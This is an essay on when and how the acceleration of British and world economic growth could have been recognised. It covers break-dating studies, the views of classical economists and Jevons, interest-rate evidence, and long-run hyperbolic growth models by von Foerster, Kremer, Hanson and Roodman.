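Another criterion is how widespread the break was. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, looked for a single break between 1750 and 1800 in each of 27 series, and found one in all but coal, copper and two counts of patents. Trend growth rose from 0.6% to 1.6% a year in woollen cloth after 1773, and from 1.2% to 2.4% in linens after 1781. Growth therefore accelerated in old industries as well as in cotton and iron, although it slowed in building and malt. For industry as a whole, the size of the change depended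 on the index. Growth rose from 0.7% to 1.7% in one version of the Crafts and Harley index, and from 1.0% to 3.4% in an index by Hoffmann that gave too much weight to cotton and iron.

### Rival dates

Other researchers have used a computer to choose the dates. *War, pandemics, and modern economic growth in Europe* (Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero, 2022) applies Bai and Perron's method to GDP per person in Britain, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, Italy and Spain over about seven centuries. *Long-run growth empirics and new challenges for unified theory* (Greasley, Madsen and Wohar, 2013) allows at most two breaks per country, and Crafts and Mills report its dates for Britain.

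| Study | British series | Choice of dates | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafts and Mills | GDP per person, 1270–1913 | by eye, then checked for fit | 1348–52, 1663, 1707, 1822 |
| Crafts and Mills | GDP, 1270–1913 | by eye, then checked for fit | 1348–52, 1476, 1781 |
| Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero | GDP per person, 1270–2019 | algorithm | 1350, 1434, 1526, 1628, 1708, 1834, 1919 |
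| Greasley, Madsen and Wohar | Broadberry series extended to 2011 | two breaks imposed | 1582, 1853 |
| Greasley and Oxley | industrial output, 1700–1913 | behaviour of shocks | 1780, 1851 |
| Pereira | Crafts-Harley industrial index, 1750–1800 | best single break | 1773 |
| Pereira | Hoffmann industrial index, 1750–1800 | best single break | 1780 |

The first, third and fourth rows are based largely on the same reconstruction of English output, yet their dates for the first early-modern acceleration range from 1582 to 1663. A model with only two breaks has to cover the whole period from the Black Death to the computer age, so its dates are probably compromises between several changes. When Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero allowed more breaks, they found growth of −0.02% a year before 1628, 0.77% until 1708, 0.33% until 1834 and 0.99% until 1919. Crafts and Mills found a similar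 sequence of growth rates, with the slowdown in almost the same year.

The start of the first acceleration is much less certain. The algorithm's 95% interval for it is 1626 to 1629, about 35 years before Crafts and Mills's date of 1663. One likely reason for the gap is that Crafts and Mills's trend lines have to join at the break, while the algorithm lets output jump to a new level as well as change slope. An analysis of wages and population by a different method dates the start of productivity growth to around 1600. It is safest to say only that growth in Britain first rose at some point in the seventeenth century.

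Across the six countries, breaks tend to cluster around plagues and major wars, though the study could not prove that these caused them. It also measured how long shocks last, on a scale where 0 means they vanish quickly and 1 or more means they never do. Britain scores 0.47 for 1629–1708, 0.68 for 1709–1834, 0.72 for 1835–1919 and 1.01 since 1920. On these figures, shocks during the Industrial Revolution faded slowly, and persistence kept rising afterwards. By contrast, *Technological Epochs and British Industrial Production, 1700-1992* (Greasley and Oxley, 1996) had found that shocks to industrial output were less persistent in the twentieth century than during the Industrial Revolution.

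### How long the break of 1822 would have taken to show

Crafts and Mills's estimates can also be used to calculate how soon an observer might have noticed the break of 1822, though they did not do this themselves. Trend growth rose from 0.27% a year before the break to 1.03% after it, a difference of 0.76 percentage points a year. In their model, GDP per person is typically about 7% above or below its trend.

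| Years after 1822 | Gap between new and old trend | Gap divided by typical deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8% | 1.1 |
| 18 | 14% | 2.0 |
| 30 | 23% | 3.3 |

The gap reaches the usual threshold of twice the typical deviation after about 18 years, around 1840. Even the most efficient way of combining the evidence from every year since 1822 takes about 15 years to reach it. The threshold would also have produced false alarms in two or three of the 115 years before 1822, when chance alone would have put output that far above trend if deviations follow a bell curve.

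The 7% is an average over more than six centuries. If output in the nineteenth century strayed by only 4%, the wait falls to about 11 years. If shocks were permanent and yearly changes were as large as the model implies, about 6%, the gap would take about 270 years to stand out from the noise. How soon anyone could recognise a change therefore depends heavily on whether output has a unit root.

All these figures assume an observer who had the data, knew the old trend and knew that the count should start in 1822. Nobody in 1840 had any of this. Deane and Cole's reconstruction came out in 1962, and the yearly series behind the calculation dates from this century. Without a known starting date, the observer would have had to search for the break, which requires stronger evidence than testing a date already known. Even then, a gap of 14% would show only that output was above its old path, as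 it would also have been during a long boom that later faded, like the efflorescences of earlier centuries.

Modern software would not have helped economists much in detecting a break soon after it happened. Smoothing filters are least accurate at the ends of a series, including the most recent years, so Crafts and Mills cut the first and last years from their graphs. Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero required each period between breaks to cover at least 8 to 12% of the sample. Under that rule, an economist with perfect records from 1270 onwards could not have found their break of 1834 before the 1880s. The rule also means that their results could not show any change in British growth since about 1960 as a separate break.

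### Breaks and foresight

To estimate a break, a researcher needs output data from years on both sides of it. The method can suggest how soon someone relying on output might have recognised a change, but not whether people had other reasons to expect it, such as what they knew about steam engines or coal.

The simplest forecast, that the existing trend would continue, would have been badly wrong in both 1707 and 1822. An observer in 1707 who extended the trend of the previous 44 years would have expected income per person to rise by about 160% by 1822, but on Crafts and Mills's trend it rose by 36%. An observer in 1822 who extended the slower trend since 1707 would have expected a rise of 28% by 1913, but the trend rose by about 155%.

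Knowing about earlier breaks would not have helped either. In Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero's results for the six countries, growth slowed after 13 of the 24 breaks before 1800 and rose after 14 of the 15 breaks since. A statistician in 1800 with today's methods and complete records up to that date could reasonably have thought the next break as likely to be a slowdown as a speedup. The authors think Britain's early growth might well have reversed if the population surge of the late eighteenth century had come a hundred years sooner.

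## What people expected during the Industrial Revolution

People in Britain around 1800 had no series of national output to test for breaks, but they could see cotton mills and steam engines, and some had thought hard about why economies grow. The leading economists of the time expected growth to slow and eventually stop. Other writers expected it to continue, though few explained why Britain would not stall as Holland had.

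### Why growth was supposed to end

Adam Smith discusses the end of growth in *Of the Profits of Stock* ("stock" means capital), a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). As businessmen accumulate capital, they compete harder for customers and workers, so profits fall and wages rise. New territory or new branches of trade can reverse this for a while. But a country's soil, climate and position allow it only a certain amount of wealth, its "full complement of riches". Once it reaches that limit, every trade has all the capital it can use and profits are as low as they can be. Wages fall too, until they are barely enough to keep the number of workers from shrinking. Economists call this the stationary state.

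Smith thought that perhaps no country had yet become that rich. China had long been stationary, but he blamed its laws and institutions for that. Holland seemed to him to be getting close. He wrote that England's wealth had been growing "faster and faster" since the time of Henry VIII. On Crafts and Mills's estimates, he was wrong about his own century, because total output had grown at a steady 0.60% a year since 1476 and growth in output per person had slowed after 1707.

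In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population, if nothing checks it, multiplies by the same factor each generation, while the food supply can grow by at most a fixed amount. Suppose that both start at 1, and that every 25 years population doubles, as it had in Britain's American colonies, and food increases by 1. After a century, population has reached 16 and food 5.

David Ricardo worked through an example in *On Profits*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1817). Ten men on good land grow 180 quarters of wheat (a quarter was eight bushels), which sells for £4 a quarter, or £720 in all. As population grows, farmers have to use worse land, where ten men grow only 170 quarters, then 160. The price rises until the crop from the worst land in use sells for £720. On better land, landlords take the extra crop as rent. A labourer's yearly wage has to buy three quarters of wheat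 and £12 of other goods, so wages rise with the price of wheat and leave less for profit.

| Wheat from ten men on the worst land in use (quarters) | Price per quarter | Wages of ten men | Farmer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | £4.00 | £240 | £480 |
| 170 | £4.23 | £247 | £473 |
| 160 | £4.50 | £255 | £465 |
| 150 | £4.80 | £264 | £456 |
| 140 | £5.14 | £274 | £446 |
| 36 | £20.00 | £720 | £0 |

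Long before wheat reached £20, profits would be too low to make investment worthwhile, and growth would stop. Ricardo said that he had picked the numbers at random to illustrate the principle, and he gave no date for the end of growth. He also said that better machinery and discoveries in farming checked the fall in profits "at repeated intervals", and that a country that imported its food freely could accumulate a great deal of capital before profits fell much. In the example, if better methods let ten men on the worst land grow 180 quarters again, profits go back to £480. Growth therefore ends only if improvements fail to keep pace with the need to farm worse land, and no one could calculate whether they would.

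### An economy fed by land and one fed by coal

Wrigley argues in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo failed to notice the Industrial Revolution and dismissed the possibility of one. He thinks historians have focused too much on why growth sped up and too little on why it did not stop again, as all past experience suggested it would.

Wrigley's answer is that the three economists were describing what he calls an organic economy, in which almost everything comes from plants and animals. More woollen cloth required more pasture, and more iron required more woodland to supply charcoal, so industries competed with each other and with food production for the same land. The underlying problem was a shortage of energy. As Wrigley explains in a column for VoxEU, plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in sunlight, and an organic economy has to get nearly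 all its heat and muscle power from what they capture each year.

Coal is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years, so burning it takes up almost no land. At first it replaced only firewood. People could easily use it to heat homes, salt pans and dye vats, but learning to smelt iron with it took many decades of trial and error because impurities in the coal spoiled the metal. Mechanical work still depended mostly on muscles until the steam engine turned heat into motion. After that, coal could provide the energy for almost any kind of production or transport.

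In *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* (Times Higher Education, 2005), a review of a collection of Wrigley's essays, the economist Roger Backhouse writes that in 1800 Britain would have needed 15 million acres of woodland to replace the energy it got from coal. Coal use in England and Wales roughly quadrupled over the next fifty years, so by then replacing it would have taken about 60 million acres. England and Wales cover only about 37 million.

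### Were the economists wrong?

Holland gave the three economists a good precedent for expecting growth to stall. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley 2003) compares England with Holland. In 1800 about 40% of English working men were in farming, the same share as Dutch workers in the 1670s, and 27.5% of English people lived in towns of 5,000 or more, compared with 24.7% of Dutch people in 1600. The Dutch figure rose to 33.9% in 1700, then fell to 29.5% by 1800 as the economy stagnated. England in 1800 resembled Holland a century or more earlier, so someone who knew what had happened to Holland could reasonably have expected England to stall next. Macfarlane, in *E.A. Wrigley and the Riddle of the World*, reports Wrigley's view that it was reasonable to fear this until almost the middle of the nineteenth century.

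Recent wage trends also supported the pessimists. English real wages had fallen slightly between 1730 and 1800 while the population grew quickly, much as Malthus's theory would predict.

But one of their premises was already out of date. By 1700, coal supplied about half of the energy used in England and Wales, and shipping it down the east coast occupied roughly half the tonnage of the merchant fleet. The change was hard to notice partly because it was steady. On Wrigley's figures, coal use per head doubled about every fifty years for three centuries. Around 1850, when coal supplied more than 90% of the energy, the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill still argued that diminishing returns must eventually apply to manufacturing too, because its materials came from the land. Cotton did still come from the land, though mostly from land in America.

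So their reasoning was mostly sound for an organic economy, but England was ceasing to be one. Wrigley's claim that they ruled out an industrial revolution seems to me a little too strong. He quotes Ricardo as insisting that the laws of nature would make the end of growth permanent, but in the original passage Ricardo is describing a permanent fall in the share of output that goes to profits. Smith and Ricardo ruled out endless growth, but their arguments allowed for growth lasting generations.

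The classical economists were more clearly wrong about living standards. Wrigley's chapter *The classical economists* (2016) stresses that they saw no reason to expect an expansion to leave most people better off. Output per person more than doubled between 1822 and 1913, and wages eventually rose too.

### The case for optimism

Thomas Babington Macaulay, a Whig politician and later a famous historian, made the best-known case for continued progress in an 1830 essay, a hostile review of a book by the poet Robert Southey. Southey thought English people had been happiest just before the Reformation. Macaulay imagined Britain and Ireland in 1930 with fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than in his own day. Every house would have machines that worked on principles not yet discovered, all travel would be by steam, and farmland would reach the top of Ben Nevis. He wrote that many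 people would think such a prophecy insane, and added, "We prophesy nothing."

His population figure was very close, since about 49 million people lived in the two islands by 1930. He was wrong about steam because he did not foresee the car, and he was also wrong that the top of Ben Nevis would be farmed.

Macaulay based his optimism on evidence. Mortality records showed that people were living longer, and machinery had made manufactured goods cheaper. He also listed the public debts that earlier generations had thought ruinous. In 1783, statesmen despaired over a debt of £240 million. Macaulay argued that by 1830 the country could have repaid that debt several times over if it had borrowed nothing more. He thought a member of the Parliament of 1720 would have found an accurate description of 1830 no more believable than *Gulliver's Travels*.

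This is good evidence that the country had become richer, but it is little help in working out how fast. In one passage Macaulay claimed that population had grown tenfold and wealth a hundredfold, which would make the average person ten times richer. He gave no starting date, though he was comparing his own time with the sixteenth century. On Wrigley's figures, England's population rose only about fivefold between 1561 and 1851, and the reconstructed accounts show nothing close to a tenfold rise in income per person.

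Macaulay's main argument was that a country with nothing but improvement behind it should not expect decline. A Dutch writer could have said the same in 1670, just before the Dutch economy nearly stagnated for more than a century. Macaulay suspected that Holland had kept getting richer, and by Goldstone's figures it had, but only barely. He predicted that progress would continue but did not say that it would speed up. If growth had stayed at the slow pace of the previous century, people in 1930 would have been only modestly richer.

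Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, answered the pessimists more directly than Macaulay did, by explaining how growth might continue despite a shortage of any one resource. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he argued that scientific knowledge was itself a source of physical power, and that steam had in effect given Britain millions of extra hands. He recognised that coal might run out, and suggested the tides and Iceland's hot springs as possible replacements. But he had no way of knowing whether new discoveries would arrive fast enough.

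Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, single out Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote about Britain's wealth in 1814, and the factory owner and reformer Robert Owen as others who had some sense that society was breaking with its past. They also describe a group of writers, including Babbage, who celebrated Britain's industrial progress and its technological lead over the continent. Writers could admire that lead without having a view on whether growth would last.

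### Jevons and the limits of coal

By 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons could treat rapid growth as an established fact. In *The Coal Question*, he argued that Britain's growth depended on cheap coal and would slow noticeably within a century, as miners had to dig deeper and coal became more expensive. Britain mined 83.6 million tons in 1861, and output was growing by about 3.5% a year. At that rate it would reach 2,607 million tons in 1961, which Jevons thought impossible. He thought more efficient engines would not help, because they made coal power cheaper and so encouraged people to use more coal.

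This is close to Ricardo's argument, with deep coal seams in place of poor land. Jevons was right that coal output could not keep growing by 3.5% a year, and it peaked in 1913 at under 300 million tons. But the British economy kept growing, partly because oil and other sources of energy took coal's place. Jevons had considered several alternatives to coal, including petroleum, and dismissed them. He recognised the new growth about four decades after the break of 1822, but made much the same mistake about its future as the economists who had missed it.

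### How the change got its name

When people began to speak of an "industrial revolution" roughly shows how long they took to recognize it. According to Riello and O'Brien, the term first came into common use among French, Belgian and German writers. Their earliest example is from the French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto in 1799, though he was writing about France. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui used the term in 1837, Friedrich Engels in the 1840s, and Karl Marx in the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848. Engels wrote his book on the English working class in German, and it was not translated into English until 1887.

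In Britain the term became common only towards the end of the century, helped by the historian Arnold Toynbee's *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution in England* (1884). Howe's *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes the debate that followed. Historians and economists by then all agreed that the Industrial Revolution had happened, but they argued over whether protectionist trade policy had fostered industrialisation or held it back.

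The length of the delay depends on which change in growth it is measured from. Crafts and Mills place the break in output per person in 1822. Blanqui wrote 15 years after that, and Toynbee's lectures appeared 62 years after it, which was 103 years after the break in total output in 1781. If growth first rose in the seventeenth century, the delay was more than two hundred years, and Toynbee still missed that change, since his account begins in 1760.

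Wrigley takes the late spread of the term "industrial revolution" as indirect evidence that people failed to see the change at the time. But people can notice something before they have a name for it, as Macaulay and Babbage partly did. The term also referred more to machines, factories and the condition of workers than to a growth rate. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, notes that some historians have wanted to drop the term because early growth now looks slower than people used to think.

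### What witnesses could see

Most people who wrote about the Industrial Revolution at the time saw only part of it. Riello and O'Brien point out that industry was concentrated in a few regions, while the aristocracy, the clergy and most well-known writers lived in the countryside and spent part of the year in London or Bath. Much of southern England looked as it always had. The number of English towns with more than 20,000 people rose from 15 in 1801 to 63 in 1851, but many who wrote about the new towns were more concerned with dirt, disease and disorder than with output.

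There were almost no national statistics. In the decades before the first census in 1801, the population was growing at an increasing rate, yet a significant minority of educated people thought it was stagnant or falling. If they could be wrong about the number of people, they had little chance of detecting a change of less than one percentage point a year in output per person.

Foreign visitors could compare Britain with their own countries. Riello and O'Brien examined about ninety of their diaries and travel books, mostly written between 1815 and 1851. The visitors marvelled at steam engines, iron bridges, railways and the enormous mills of Manchester, and many worried about the effects on workers. But the French economist Michel Chevalier complained that they never asked where the wealth came from. Many also arrived with strong opinions about Britain, which had just led the coalition against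 Napoleon. Some factory owners refused to let visitors in for fear of spies.

The Open University notes that contemporary accounts of progress focused on cotton and, later, on improvements to the steam engine. Cotton grew far faster than most industries, so visitors and others who judged the whole British economy by its cotton mills would have overestimated its growth. Hoffmann's index overestimated growth for much the same reason.

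Historians add a further bias when they choose what to quote. In his chapter on profits, Smith writes of both a "full complement of riches" and wealth growing "faster and faster", so historians can make him look blind or perceptive by quoting only one. Macaulay's guess about 1930 is famous partly because the population figure came true. Nobody has counted how many similar predictions failed, so one success is weak evidence that people could foresee the change.

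### What interest rates could have revealed

Prices avoid some of these problems, because a lender's expectations can affect an interest rate even if the lender never writes them down. Economists commonly express the link between interest and expected growth as

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, after subtracting inflation, and g is the growth people expect in their consumption. ρ measures their impatience, or how much they prefer having something now to a year later. θ measures how quickly the value they place on an extra pound falls as they get richer.

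People who expect to be richer next year have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If θ is 2 and they expect to consume 1% more next year, an extra pound will be worth about 2% less to them then than it is now. They will lend only if interest makes up for that 2% as well as for their impatience. When everyone expects faster growth, interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Economists have recently used the same reasoning to ask whether financial markets expect AI to speed up growth.

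Suppose that ρ is 1% and that lenders in 1822 correctly foresaw growth rising from 0.27% to 1.03% a year.

| | Real interest rate before | Real interest rate after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 1.27% | 2.03% | 0.76 points |
| θ = 2 | 1.54% | 3.06% | 1.52 points |

The best record of British interest rates comes from consols, government bonds that paid 3% a year on their face value and had no fixed repayment date. Their yield (the yearly payment divided by the market price) was close to 3% in the early 1750s. It rose above 5% at the end of the American War of Independence, fell to a little over 3% in 1792, and reached about 6% in the late 1790s, during the war with revolutionary France. It declined after 1815 and was again a little over 3% by 1850.

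Yields therefore fell during the decades when growth sped up. The equation predicts that they would have risen if investors had seen the acceleration coming and nothing else had changed. But much else changed, mostly because of war. Wartime governments borrowed heavily, which pushed rates up, and lenders had to consider the risk of defeat or default. Lenders also had to worry about inflation, because from 1797 to 1821 the Bank of England did not have to exchange its notes for gold. These influences moved yields by as much as three percentage points, about twice the larger rise in the table. As they faded after 1815, the resulting fall in yields could have hidden a smaller rise caused by better prospects.

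Consol yields are also hard to interpret because prices fell after 1815. If lenders expected the fall, real interest rates were higher than the yields. The government could also repay consols at face value, which discouraged investors from paying much more than that and so kept the yield from falling far below 3%. Rates on private loans are no easier to interpret, because the law capped them at 5% for most of the period.

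Smith faced a similar problem after the Seven Years' War of 1756–63, when the interest rate for private borrowers with good credit in London rose from 4% or 4.5% to 5%. He attributed the rise to Britain's new territory and trade, which offered profitable uses for capital. A more pessimistic observer could have blamed the cost of the war, and no one could tell from the interest rate alone which explanation was right.

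Comparing countries does not help much either. Smith collected the following rates and gave his impression of how each economy was doing.

| Place | Interest rate reported by Smith | Smith's view of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Holland | 2% for the government, 3% for good private borrowers | very rich, perhaps near its limit |
| England before the Seven Years' War | 3% for the government, 3.5–4.5% for good private borrowers | growing faster and faster |
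| Scotland | seldom under 5% | poorer, and advancing more slowly than England |
| American and West Indian colonies | 6–8% | growing rapidly |
| China | 12% | long stationary |
| Bengal | 40–60% for farmers | ruined |

Holland, England and the colonies fit the equation, since interest rates were higher where growth was faster, but the other three do not. Smith attributed China's high rate to insecure property, and said that lenders generally charge more where courts do not enforce contracts.

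He also interpreted low interest rates differently, as a sign that a country already had plenty of capital. An investor who agreed with Smith and Ricardo could have seen the fall in consol yields after 1815 as evidence that Britain was approaching the stationary state.

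## Curves fitted to thousands of years of world output

Records of British output, wages and interest rates cover one country for a few centuries, and growth changed pace only a few times in that period. Some researchers have instead looked for a pattern in the growth of world output over thousands of years. If there is one, the Industrial Revolution may have been part of a much longer acceleration that people could in principle have expected, and growth may accelerate further.

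### Growth that rises with size

Most of this work uses a single equation:

g = s × y^B

Here g is the yearly growth rate, y is the world's output or population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on y. If B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on y, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. With B at 0.55, doubling output raises the growth rate by 46%.

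Suppose that the first doubling takes 1,000 years.

| Doubling | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2nd | 1,000 | 683 | 500 |
| 3rd | 1,000 | 467 | 250 |
| 5th | 1,000 | 218 | 63 |
| 10th | 1,000 | 32 | 2 |
| All later doublings included | no limit | 3,155 | 2,000 |

When B is above zero, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The curve reaches infinity in 1 ÷ (B × g) years, where g is the current annual growth rate. At 3% growth a year, that is 33 years if B is 1 and 61 years if B is 0.55. Some writers call growth hyperbolic only when B is 1, others whenever B is above zero.

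### Infinite population on a Friday in November

The best-known curve of this kind comes from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which collected 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years and found that B was close to 1.

Their explanation was that people affect one another's chances of survival. If two separate groups each grow by 1% a year, together they also grow by 1%, and their combined size makes no difference. But people compete for resources, which slows growth, and they copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. If copying matters more, a larger population grows faster. The fitted formula was

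population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula goes to infinity on 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* takes the choice of date as a sign that he was partly joking. He proposed holding population at a chosen level, for example by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
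|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For about thirty years the formula worked well. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). But the population growth rate had stopped rising long before the population diverged from the curve. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) puts the peak at 2.1% a year in 1968, and the rate has since halved. The demographer Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, puts it in the early 1960s. To stay on the curve, growth would have had to reach 3% by 1994 and 14% by 2020.

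The law broke down within about eight years of its publication, but population did not fall below the curve until around 1993. Anyone who compared only actual population with the curve would have missed the breakdown for about 25 years.

The pattern behind von Foerster's forecast broke down because parents began to have fewer children as child survival improved. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by 2015–20. When the predicted day passed, a little over eight billion people were alive. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports UN projections that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, says that von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he mistook a passing demographic pattern for a timeless law.

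### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a firmer basis in economics. He started from the fact that one person's use of an idea does not stop others from using it. A plough can work only one field at a time, but every farmer can copy its design. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

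In a Malthusian economy with constant income per person, population growth equals TFP growth divided by α, the importance of land. Combining this with Kremer's assumption about ideas gives

- TFP growth = c × population
- population growth = TFP growth ÷ α = (c ÷ α) × population

where c is a constant. Population growth is therefore proportional to population, so B is 1.

To test this, Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years and compared the growth rate in each interval with the population at its start. Under exponential growth, the two would be unrelated. He estimated B at 1.22 (standard error 0.11) in one version of the test, using data up to 1960, and at 1.03 in another.

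He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This comparison is more persuasive than another curve fitted to the same world totals. But there were only a handful of regions, and they also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

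Kremer's mechanism also suggests why the acceleration ended. It depends on population rising with output, and that link broke when richer parents began to have smaller families. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain both the long acceleration and the steadier growth that followed. People in 1960 could have known that the curve depended on this link, but they would still have had to predict the fall in birth rates.

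### Three modes of growth

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that there had been one continuous acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes world output over two million years as a series of exponential modes, each much faster than the last.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Became the largest part | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
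| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

By these figures, the farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times faster than the farming economy. However, the 6.3 years is an estimate of the doubling time that the industrial economy is heading toward. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and its most recent doubling, from 2000 to 2019, took 19 years. At those rates, the industrial economy grows only about 50 or 60 times faster than the farming economy did.

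The size of the jump also depends on how the modes combine. The table comes from a formula that lets one mode replace another suddenly or gradually. Hanson also tried adding up four exponentials, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that version, the change from farming to industry has two stages. A mode with a doubling time of 58 years takes over in 1730, a speedup of about 15-fold, and one with a doubling time of 15 years takes over in 1903, a further speedup of about 4-fold.

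Both versions fit much better than a hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But a closer fit is unsurprising, because each version has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three.

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that its speedup would resemble earlier ones, including the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting societies. In his preferred version, output would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the four-exponential version, the doubling time could be from about 18 days to four years. If industry lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the preferred version would put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, and the four-exponential version would put it between 1963 and 2162. Hanson concluded that a transition might come within the next century.

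His account also suggests looking for early signs inside the old economy, where a new mode may grow quickly for a long time while it is still too small to affect the total. Hanson noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. In principle, someone in 1800 could have noticed this. But as Hanson says, many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and nearly all slow down before they change its overall growth rate, so an observer in 1800 would have needed some reason to think science was different.

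### A curve with random shocks

David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to the single curve and added chance. In Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, growth at each moment is

g = s × y^B + δ + a random shock

where δ allows for a slow loss or gain that does not depend on size. The shocks have lasting effects. A plague makes the economy smaller, a smaller economy grows more slowly, and so later inventions come later too. Kremer's method ignored this and treated each interval's error as separate. In simulated histories where Roodman knew the true value of B, Kremer's method gave estimates that were almost three times as spread out as his own.

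In Roodman's account, as in Kremer's, technology causes growth to accelerate. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills, its output doubles. If its technology also doubles in the same generation, output rises fourfold. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can triple all four, and output rises ninefold. Growth speeds up because the economy invests part of its output in technology as well as in everything else.

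Roodman fitted the equation to 36 estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and found B to be 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Growth takes off by 3000 BC in some of his simulated histories and has not taken off by AD 5000 in others. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, half of them reach infinity by 2047. Under the fitted equation, the chance that output never reaches infinity is less than one in 10^68.

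Since infinite output is impossible, Roodman treats this result as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the time inventions take to spread or the natural resources that production uses up. In a related model where growth depletes natural resources, he found that output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

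The model also fails some tests of its predictions. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predicted range. If the model were right, output would have about a one in twenty chance of being that high, and about a one in ten chance of being that extreme in either direction. That result alone is weak evidence against the model, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each prediction used all the data up to the previous date. If the model were right, three results in a row above the 90th percentile would have a probability of about one in a thousand. Since 1990, output has consistently been in the low part of the predicted range.

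The equation also fails for income per person. When fitted to that series, it predicts that income per person would typically have reached infinity by 6600 BC. Any law of this kind therefore applies to total output or population, and even if correct, it does not explain why living standards began to rise.

### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the figures behind these curves and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book that was decades old by then.

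The book is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and Roodman relies on it too. McEvedy and Jones defended their early figures by writing that they had not "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published totals are usually within 30% of theirs, but Roodman points out that later authors mostly copied or adjusted earlier figures, so this agreement confirms little. He also found that one figure Hanson uses, half a million people about 750,000 years ago, seems to rest on an arithmetical error, since the assumptions behind it imply nearly ten million.

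Output figures are even less reliable, because researchers calculate them from population. Roodman assumes that people in 10,000 BC lived on $400 a year, and that before 1500 income per person rose and fell with population. In his series, income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although the Black Death made survivors in Europe richer. The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson adapted, estimated early incomes from population growth. Such a series cannot provide an independent test of the relationship between output and population.

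In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used a simple calculation to show that the evidence for an early acceleration depends on how much the world economy grew between AD 1 and 1700. If it grew fivefold, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have sped up long before the Industrial Revolution. If it only doubled, the same rate would imply about 60-fold growth over the earlier period. The usual population figures show a rise of roughly that size, so there would be no sign of an acceleration.

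The evidence that growth rose between the spread of farming and 1700 depends on the estimate for AD 1 being right to within a factor of about two. One widely used database gives a range of plus or minus 75% for that year. Christiano accepted that errors of this size could remove the evidence for an acceleration.

Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient figures would change his result. He moved all of them up or down together, by more for older dates, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. He did not test errors in opposite directions, such as a figure for AD 1 that is too high and a figure for 5000 BC that is too low.

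### A steady climb or a few steps

Garfinkel thinks a one-off change explains the record at least as well as a steady acceleration. In his account, growth was slow and irregular before about 1500, then rose over a few centuries for reasons specific to that time and settled at a new level. He cites Wrigley's distinction between organic economies and those that burn coal. The spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas after 1492 may also have raised population growth without any underlying law of acceleration.

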